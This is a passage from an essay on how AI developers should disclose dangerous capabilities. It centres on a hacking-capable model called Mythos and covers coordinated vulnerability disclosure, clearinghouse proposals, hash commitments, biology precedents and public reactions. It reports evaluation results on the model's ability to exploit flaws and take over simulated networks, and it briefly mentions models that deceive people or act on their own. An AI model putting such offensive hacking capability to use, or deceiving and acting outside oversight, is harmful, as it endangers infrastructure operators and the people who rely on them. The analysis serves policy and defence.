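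Delay can be a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Outsiders cannot easily confirm a delay to a private schedule, and they don't know whether the company would have been ready sooner. Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision.

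A warning's content can also hurt the company that issues it. A report that a model is very good at hacking makes its maker look capable, but a report that staff struggle to control the model suggests that the company may be unable to sell it. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day Mills published the employees' fears, though one morning's trading does not establish the cause. Still, a company that volunteers unflattering findings gives better evidence of sincerity than one that reveals only impressive ones.

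Finally, a developer can state its conflicts of interest alongside the warning, as medical researchers do. These would include a coming share sale, the price it plans to charge for the withheld model, and any shortage of computing power that would have limited sales anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The company should also say who selected the evidence. Amodei has acknowledged that in Anthropic's long reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

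Stating a conflict of interest does not remove it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf concluded that Amodei should not decide how fast the industry moves.

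## The case for disclosure through an outside body

On the third view, a developer should report a dangerous finding to an outside body, probably a government office, because the developer may have reasons both to exaggerate the finding and to hide it. The outside body checks the finding, warns the people who can reduce the danger, and decides what to tell the public and when. Supporters take this idea from computer security. They hope it will give defenders a head start without alerting attackers, and that no company will be the only judge of its own model.

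### How coordinated disclosure works for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's program can publish it, which helps attackers until a repair arrives, or tell only the program's maker, who may ignore it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from a centre that coordinates such cases, divides the process into six phases:

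1. A finder discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker or, if necessary, to a coordinator.
3. The recipient checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The maker prepares and tests a repair.
5. The parties publish the flaw together with the repair.
6. Organisations that use the software install the repair.

A coordinator becomes useful when a flaw affects several makers, when the finder and the maker disagree, or when an attack could disrupt major infrastructure, though many cases don't need one. CERT/CC advises everyone involved to keep asking who else needs to know what, and when, until the answer is nobody. It also warns that a leak becomes more likely the longer the secrecy lasts.

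A deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. The usual limit has been 90 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applied it strictly. Under its *90+30 policy*, a maker had 90 days to release a repair, and the team published the details 30 days after the release so that users had time to install it. If the maker had no repair by day 90, the team normally published anyway. The limit fell to seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

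AI is now leading organisations to shorten these limits. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has abolished the extra 30 days and will cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws it reports from January 2027. Both organisations reason that if one model can find a flaw, an attacker with another model may find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to eventually burn out and give up.

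### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Once a software maker has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, attackers gain little from knowing about it. No similar repair exists for a model's capability, because a model that can find flaws in almost any program can still do so after defenders have fixed the first thousand. The developer can put safeguards on its own model but has no control over the next company's model.

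In software, the deadline puts pressure on the company whose product has the flaw. But when an AI developer finds a dangerous capability in its own model, much of the protective work falls to hospitals, water companies and others who had no part in building it. If they were not ready by day 90, publication would hurt them more than it hurt the developer.

A coordinator, like the developer, could privately warn only a small fraction of the organisations that a general hacking ability threatens. It would also find it hard to say when the work was finished. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero often went back and forth with a software maker over whether a single flaw counted as fixed. Nobody has defined when a society is ready for a model.

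A smaller reform in software disclosure also adapts poorly to AI models. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would try naming the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the flaw itself secret (Willis, 2025). This reveals little, because people already assume that large programs contain flaws. A similar notice about a new AI capability would create an idea hazard by revealing that the capability is possible.

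Developers have adopted coordinated disclosure for the flaws their models find. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), like Anthropic's, covers flaws in other people's software. A company can follow such a policy without telling outsiders that it has built a model that is dangerously good at finding such flaws.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The June 2024 early-warning proposal, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, is meant to close this gap in the United States. Anyone who found a dangerous capability, whether a developer, a hired tester such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, ideally a government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to the agencies and companies able to act on them.

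For each kind of danger, one agency would lead a standing working group. A report about hacking could then go to officials and companies that already worked together. The coordinator would rank reports by how much damage is possible and how easily someone could cause it, using a scheme adapted from software security that produces a recommended action rather than a score. The proposal estimates that the office would cost about $8 million a year, employ 15 people and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them at first from five to ten companies.

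The interviews and research behind the proposal revealed four gaps:

- **Evaluation:** tests were unreliable, and experts did not agree on which capabilities counted as dangerous.
- **Reporting:** companies feared leaks and legal trouble. Even checking a finding could be a crime, for example if a tester confirmed that a model could design an illegal drug by making the drug.
- **Coordination:** no American office had the job and the resources to collect reports and pass them on.
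- **Defence:** no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

In the proposal's main example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The government's cybersecurity agency confirms the finding, and officials and the company use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. Experience since the proposal was published suggests that repairs would take longer than in this example. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of 629, about one in eight, that the maintainers had repaired. Some of the reports were recent, but the clearinghouse would face the same problem, since it could send warnings faster than anyone could act on them.

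None of the proposal's seven recommendations sets a date for telling the public. Without one, disclosure through an outside body could become private handling that involves more people.

### Which facts go to whom

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, focus more on what each recipient should see. Developers would tell only the government about a model's design, training data and computing power, and about any planned training runs. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards with the government, other developers and independent experts in fields such as biology and computer security.

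The experts would advise officials and could notice dangers that officials lacked the training to recognise. Only rival developers that contributed information would receive warnings. This would discourage free-riding, but a careless company that stayed out would get no warnings, even though warning it might benefit the public most.

Developers have several reasons not to report dangers, and Kolt and colleagues suggest a remedy for each. A company that fears for its reputation could report to other developers anonymously, although they might guess its identity from the tests it describes. One that fears being the only company to report could join others in paying a deposit, which they would get back in stages as they reported honestly. Legislators could protect companies from liability for what they report and punish deliberate misreporting. A duty to report test results might still lead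 some developers to test less thoroughly, because they would then have less to report.

Under this scheme, rivals would learn about new capabilities almost routinely. Anyone who worries mainly about a race between developers would prefer the clearinghouse, where the coordinator could decide case by case whether a rival needed to know.

The rules of 2025 and 2026 adopted parts of both proposals. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required developers to give the federal government their test results. State offices, the EU's AI Office and the June 2026 clearinghouse for software flaws now do parts of the coordinator's job, and the Frontier Model Forum's members-only warnings resemble the reciprocity rule. But no single body is required to check a finding, warn the defenders and decide whether to publish it, and no rule gives independent scientists access to the reports.

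### Proving later what a developer knew

If a report stays secret for months, the public needs a way to check afterwards that nobody has rewritten it. A cryptographic hash, like those Anthropic published for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, can provide one. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company puts everything it knows about a flaw into one file, including the name of the software, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the problem. The file follows a strict format, because changing even one space would change the hash. A standard formula, SHA-3-512, then converts the file into the hash, a string of 512 bits.

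Once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can apply the same formula to it and compare the two strings. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different files that produce the same string. That would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by any known method, far more than all the world's computers could make.

The public record becomes more detailed in stages. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, readers see only the string and a date. After it sends the report, they also see how severe the flaw is, and when the deadline passes they can see the software's name and the file. The record contained 7,349 strings on 2 November 2026. Anthropic never removes a string, because a company that could do so might commit to many contradictory predictions, reveal the one that came true and delete the others. Anthropic can mark a string as withdrawn without revealing the file, but readers can count how often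 it does so.

Publishing a hash does not force anyone to reveal the file on time. Nearly three weeks after the record went online, the security firm VulnCheck noted that ten flaws were still secret past Anthropic's 90-day deadline. In November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already past the limit. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the record to prove when the company knew something.

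A developer could use the same method for a dangerous capability by hashing its test report on the day of the finding and giving the file to the outside body. It should first add a long random number to the file, because an outsider could otherwise guess the wording of a short report, hash the guess and compare the result with the published hash. The developer could also publish a hash of its test records every month, whatever they contained, so that a new hash would not suggest that something was wrong. If a scandal followed, investigators could establish what the company had written down and roughly when, but not whether its tests were any good.

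### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have twice faced a similar choice about dangerous knowledge. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. On 12 October eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with orders to destroy them after review (Scientific American, *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*).

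In December the board advised against publishing the methods. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that the journals were to print the papers with significant cuts, and selected scientists were to receive the full versions. The board feared that someone would misuse the details. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported that it also feared publication would attract more laboratories to the work and make an accidental release more likely.

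The board changed its mind on 30 March 2012, after both teams revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Members had also seen unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information, according to NIH (2012), the government's main funder of medical research. The US health secretary agreed in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

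The case shows that an outside body can weigh evidence the public cannot see and reverse its advice when that evidence changes. But the board took 170 days from the first deliveries to its final advice, and a third of the votes were against publishing Fouchier's paper. Its original compromise required a way to give the details only to trusted scientists. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board called for better procedures for communicating such research.

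Scientists warned about mirror bacteria through less official channels. These organisms do not exist yet. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Worried researchers first discussed the danger privately with specialists in other fields. Then 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* on 12 December 2024, together with a technical report of about 300 pages, and argued that nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had earlier hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Scientists and funders discussed the question at public conferences the following year.

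Private discussion did little harm in that case because the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. They had time to test their reasoning before going public, which they had to do because they wanted every laboratory in the world to avoid the work. A developer with a finished model may have only weeks before a competitor catches up, but it could still follow the same order and let outside specialists look for mistakes before it alarms everyone else.

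### An invented finding, day by day

Suppose a developer finds that an unfinished model can take control of the small computers that run pumps in waterworks. The company, the coordinator and the results below are fictional, but several of the time limits come from the software policies.

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model takes over eight of ten pump controllers in a test. The developer limits internal use and tightens security around the weights. | A few staff |
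| 1 | The developer sends the coordinator a report and publishes a hash of each section. | Coordinator |
| 2–9 | Government testers repeat seven of the eight attacks on isolated equipment. Models already on sale fail at all of them. | Government testers |
| 10 | The coordinator sends each of the four manufacturers the flaws in its own product and gives it 90 days. | Manufacturers |
| 14 | The coordinator asks other leading developers to test their models on industrial equipment, without describing the method. | Rivals' safety teams, in outline |
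| 25 | One manufacturer has not replied for 15 days. The coordinator asks the cybersecurity agency in its country to step in. | Foreign agency |
| 45 | The other three manufacturers release repairs. The coordinator urges water companies to install them but does not mention the model. | Water companies, about the flaws only |
| 60 | A rival reports that its newest model can carry out the same attacks. | Coordinator |
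| 70 | The coordinator announces the capability, what the testers confirmed and how operators can protect themselves. | Everyone, in outline |
| 75 | The coordinator publishes the details of the repaired flaws, 30 days after the repairs. | Everyone |
| 100 | The fourth manufacturer still has no repair. The coordinator names its product and tells operators to disconnect it from the internet. | Everyone |
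| 130 | The coordinator publishes the last flaw, and the developer publishes its report without the attack code. | Everyone |

The developer hashes the report in sections so it can publish some and keep others secret. If it hashed the whole report as one file, nobody could check a version with the attack code removed against the hash.

The rival's report on day 60 would lead the coordinator to announce before the 90-day limit, because attackers may soon get a capability that a second developer already has. The coordinator would also announce early if the secret leaked or someone attacked a waterworks in this way.

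On day 100 the coordinator has no good option. Project Zero would publish the unrepaired flaw to keep its deadline credible. Anthropic says it will agree a timetable with makers of critical infrastructure software, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In this case, the coordinator warns operators at once and delays publishing the technical details by 30 days, which protects only operators who can disconnect their pumps. Even if all four manufacturers had met the deadline, the model could still look for flaws in the next product.

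### Slow or captured bodies

The fictional coordinator confirms the finding in eight days. The biosecurity board took months to review two papers, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after its staff began using it. Checking can also take longer than discovery. Anthropic reported that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November 2026, but that outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. A clearinghouse would receive far fewer reports, but its staff would have to test an unfamiliar model for each one, perhaps with equipment they did not own.

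An outside body can also become too close to the companies it oversees. It would depend on a handful of developers for access to models and for much of its technical knowledge, and its staff might hope to work for them. Its officials could gradually adopt the companies' view of what is too sensitive to publish. Kolt and colleagues want to include independent experts, but experts who had promised secrecy could object only in private. A default publication date would help more, because officials who wanted to stay silent would have to give reasons for an extension.

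### Governments that want the capability

A government that receives a report about a powerful hacking model may want to use it, as the United States has hoarded zero-days. The US Defense Department has used Mythos to find and repair flaws across the government, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. That use is defensive, but the same department would benefit from a model that could break into an adversary's systems. A coordinator in the same government might face pressure to delay its warnings.

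Officials may also take the model away from people using it for protection. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the US export directive of June 2026, which recalled Mythos 5 worldwide, came three days after vetted defenders received the model. A developer that expects such a response has a reason to report late or vaguely.

The developer can partly protect itself and others by reporting each flaw to the software's maker at the same time as it informs the government. Officials then couldn't keep the flaw open by staying silent. But this does not work for the model's capability, because the government would still know about the model, and no software maker could remove the temptation with a repair.

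### No body with worldwide standing

The 2024 clearinghouse proposal covers only the United States and leaves other countries to later research. The flu papers had already shown the difficulty of coordinating across borders. HealthDay (2012) reported that *Science* still held back Fouchier's paper after American officials had approved publication, while it waited for Dutch regulators. The United States and the Netherlands disagreed even though they were allies and both governments could read the paper. An American coordinator could not compel a Chinese developer to report a dangerous model, and Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that the coordinator was telling them everything about an American one.

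Even friendly governments can feel left out. Financial regulators in the United States, Europe, Australia and Asia have coordinated their monitoring of Mythos. The Next Web reports that regulators had pressed in private for Anthropic's partners to share their findings more widely, because the programme excluded most bank supervisors. Governments could build on these contacts by having a body in each country take reports from that country's developers and pass warnings to the others. They could set this up faster than a new international agency, but each government could still withhold warnings about the capabilities it most wanted for itself.

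## Whether public warnings cause panic or disbelief

A developer that stays silent because it fears panic or expects nobody to believe a warning is predicting how people will react. The Mythos announcement provides some evidence about both predictions, but only if panic and disbelief are defined by what an observer could see.

Panic here means hasty, harmful action that people would not have taken after a few days of checking. Customers might empty their accounts at a sound bank, or a hospital might install an untested repair that shuts down its own systems. Disbelief means refusing to accept a warning or to prepare for the danger. Strong language doesn't count as panic. Newport recounts that the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign", but a column like that does harm only if readers act rashly on it. People who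 call a warning exaggerated but still repair their software don't fully disbelieve it.

### Meetings between officials and banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and its purpose on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

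The announcement probably did not cause this meeting, although people often cite the meeting as a sign of how much alarm the announcement caused. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had no doubt that the meeting reflected those discussions. If so, officials were responding to a private warning and would have called the banks in even if Anthropic had told the public nothing. The meeting was private, but unnamed sources described it to reporters two days later.

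Other countries followed. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks on 10 April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda of two industry groups due to meet within a fortnight. That was less hurried than suggested by a Reuters report, carried by The Express Tribune (2026), of "urgent talks" between British financial regulators, the government's cybersecurity agency and major banks. One of the industry groups met on 22 April and declared the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

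An industry's own statement that it is prepared is weak evidence that it is. The regulators followed up on 15 May, when the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms that they had to be able to prevent, detect, contain and respond to faster attacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) lists the steps they expected, starting with governance and strategy.

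In these meetings, officials asked banks to prepare by looking for weaknesses. No account of the meetings describes an order to close a service or a rush by customers to withdraw money. By 12 May, technical staff were already fixing scores of weaknesses at large and small banks, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The American executive order of June is also hard to call panicked, since it came eight weeks after the announcement and requested only voluntary cooperation from companies.

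Some security specialists still thought governments had overreacted. Insurance Journal quoted Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, who called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would work in practice. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most attacks still did not use AI. A warning can do harm even when nobody panics, because an official who spends a month on Mythos has less time for ordinary ransomware.

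### Share prices and repairs

Investors came closer to panic than officials did. On 9 April, two days after the announcement, shares in the security companies Zscaler and CrowdStrike fell by 11.4% and 7.5%, and Palo Alto Networks lost 3.9%. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* noted that the broader market rose that day. Investors seem to have feared that AI would replace the security companies' products. If they had expected a wave of successful attacks, they would have had reason to sell shares in banks and retailers too.

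Investors' fear did not last. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 70% each between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. People who sold on 9 April acted quickly and lost money, which fits the definition of panic. However, share prices move for many reasons, and the sales did not weaken anyone's defences. Secrecy would not reliably have prevented a sell-off. The same two companies' shares had already fallen by 5% on 27 March, after Anthropic's draft leaked, according to Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026).

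Repairs increased sharply. According to Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Mozilla made 25 security fixes to Firefox in January and 423 in April, of which Mythos accounted for 271. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

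Those 21 organisations had access to the model through Glasswing, so their figures reflect access and money more than the public warning. There is less evidence about organisations outside the programme. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries" after April, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as Mythos moment fails to cheer investors* (2026). Kurtz sells security products, so he has an interest in reporting high demand, and inquiries don't show that companies fixed anything. But they do suggest that companies outside the programme had heard the warning and taken it seriously.

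### Why critics doubted the warning

Disbelief was much easier to find than panic. NewsX's *Mythos drama Meta AI chief scientist Yann LeCun comments on Mythos AI* reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the affair on 9 April as "BS from self-delusion". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accepted that the model posed a cybersecurity risk but said that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics".

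In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government oversight, but bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" and referred readers to the AI security expert Heidy Khlaaf for the reasons. In a harsher second post, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that Anthropic had made the Firefox test easier by removing the browser's sandbox, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Marcus concluded that "we were played".

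The first of these reasons was correct, and Anthropic had disclosed it. The model's success rate also fell from 72% to 4.4% without the two flaws that most of the exploits relied on.

Another reason for doubt was that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of serious flaws from 198 reports checked by experts it had hired. If Anthropic had picked those reports at random, the 89% agreement on severity would probably be accurate to within four or five percentage points. But outsiders did not know how it had picked them, and choosing reports that looked convincing would have made the rest seem better than they were.

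At first, the public record favored the doubters. Live in the Future reported that VulnCheck could tie only one publicly recorded flaw to Glasswing. Coordinated disclosure was part of the reason. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 of the flaws Anthropic's models had reported. Later models found some of these, so the figure does not prove the April claim exactly, but it makes it very unlikely that the total was invented or wildly inflated.

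Most of the critics rejected Anthropic's account of its own lead, but few disbelieved the warning so completely that they refused to prepare. Marcus, for example, wrote that the country needed to get its "regulatory and technical house in order".

### The dispute over small models

The doubters relied heavily on one experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described how the security company Aisle gave eight small or cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Each model answered a single question without tools. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Only one fully explained the harder, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

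After publication, a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD code that had been repaired. Fort then ran six models three times each on the old and repaired code. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one consistently classified the repaired version as safe, and three reported a nonexistent flaw in it in every run.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objected that Aisle had already done the hard part by showing the models where to look. Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw, and ran each model eight times per flaw. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding, although three came close. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the right function, the three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 was fully correct once in eight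 attempts, and Google's Gemini missed the flaw every time.

Semgrep's experiment does not fully refute Aisle's. DeepSeek R1 was the only model tested in both, so Semgrep did not test the small model that had done best in Aisle's experiment. Aisle also argued that a well-designed scanner could narrow the search automatically, and its *System Over Model* later reported that small models had found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the code for them. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a security tester, *System Over Model* did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw. Both companies sell tools for finding flaws, and the review noted that Schneier, who had cited Aisle's result, appeared to be an Aisle adviser.

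The experiment sounded more impressive as people retold it. Newport presented it as two separate findings, by Fort and by the head of Hugging Face, until a reader commented that the latter had only been quoting Fort. Fort had been more careful, and wrote that the tests did not show that small models could find the flaw and build a working attack on their own.

Even if Aisle was entirely right, its result would be a poor reason to relax. Wiblin argued that if cheap models can find serious flaws, attackers already have that capability, so there is more reason for a strong response. The small-model test weakens Anthropic's claim to a unique model and the case for restricting it, but not the case for telling people to repair their software. Fort himself worried that organisations would conclude they needed a model they couldn't have and would put off using the tools already on sale.

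### What independent testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. It estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

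The simulated company network was easier to attack than a real one because no defenders were watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

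In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both scored near the maximum. On a harder test of 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, Mythos reached the most severe level of attack on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*.

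Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws, because spending on the search had jumped along with the number of recorded flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos scanned curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, it reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding 8 to 10 months, so there may have been little left to find.

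This evidence supports a narrower warning than the one many people heard. Anthropic was right that Mythos could turn flaws into attacks much better than its predecessors, though AI had already been finding flaws for some time, as the critics said. Neither side's evidence supports Friedman's claim that any criminal with Mythos could break into any infrastructure system.

### Whether people changed their minds

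Some commentators claimed more than Anthropic had shown. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in April that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the claim because Anthropic had not shown that the model could get through every layer of a well-protected system, but he still believed AI had become a huge problem for computer security. Stenberg had expected a long list of flaws in curl. After receiving a short one, he called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

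By late June the argument about Anthropic's honesty mattered less, because the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a joint call to action on AI-enabled attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious users. Governments evidently still took the warnings seriously, whatever they thought of Anthropic, which had given the first one.

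Public opinion is harder to judge, because no poll seems to have asked people before and after April whether they believed warnings from AI companies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online on 10 and 11 June. Of these, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Compulsory government review of the most capable models was preferred by 65%, and voluntary review by 22%. People would probably not have answered this way if they had dismissed the danger as advertising. But a single survey cannot show a change, and respondents may have been thinking of jobs or data centres when they said they were concerned.

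### Research on panic and false alarms

Sociologists have studied panic in disasters since the 1950s and have found little of it. *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (Clarke, 2002) summarises decades of research on floods, earthquakes, fires and tornadoes, in which people rarely lost control and often helped strangers. Even apparent exceptions tend to involve less panic than first reported. In 1979 eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by the Who in Cincinnati, and newspapers described a stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson read the witnesses' statements to the police and found that many in the crowd had tried to help those around them.

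These findings weaken the claim that the public cannot cope with a warning, but they come mostly from physical dangers that people could see. In a financial scare, a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has a sensible reason to withdraw too, so calm individuals can together ruin a sound bank. A developer would have better grounds for briefing the affected companies before the public if its model threatened banks in particular than if it threatened browsers. Clarke and Chess (2008) add in *Elites and Panic* that officials who expect the public to panic may withhold information or overreact themselves. Anyone looking for panic after a warning about AI should therefore watch ministers and executives as closely as the public.

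There is better evidence that false alarms do damage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the storms and places, it found that expected deaths and injuries were higher in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, a typical amount of variation between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. People who had heard many false alarms were probably slower to take shelter, although the study measured casualties and not behavior.

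The argument that a doubtful warning reduces a developer's credibility therefore has some support, but tornado warnings are only loosely comparable. A family in Oklahoma may hear several a year from one weather service and know within an hour whether each was right. Warnings that an AI model is too dangerous to release have been few and have come from different companies, and people still disagree about whether the one in 2019 was false. There are too few cases to calculate a false-alarm rate, and one company's false alarm may not make the public doubt the others.

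Experiments can test the effect of false alarms more directly. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers decided on a series of simulated winter nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty for leaving them untreated on a freezing night. The volunteers saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied between groups how often that advice was a false alarm. Decisions were worse when false alarms were very common or very rare, and a modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling volunteers how likely it was to freeze did more to improve their decisions, and they also followed the advice more often.

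This suggests that a developer may protect a warning's credibility better by stating the uncertainty than by waiting until the danger is certain. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on a network without defenders. A hospital or a bank can plan better with that result than if it is told only that a model is dangerous. But the volunteers learned after every decision whether the roads had frozen, and they knew what each mistake would cost. Someone deciding how much to spend on defences against a withheld model doesn't get that feedback or know what a mistake would cost.

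## Whether an announcement speeds up rivals

Even a warning that people believe and act on can do harm if it leads a less careful developer to gain the same capability sooner. This could happen in three ways. A rival may learn that the capability is possible and decide to fund an attempt. It may learn how to build the capability from a published method, the model's own answers or stolen files. Or it may already know both and speed up because its investors, customers or government do not want it to fall behind.

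Rivals learn little about how a model was built from an announcement without technical detail, so whether it speeds them up depends mostly on what they already knew to be possible and how hard they were already trying.

### A race in which safety costs speed

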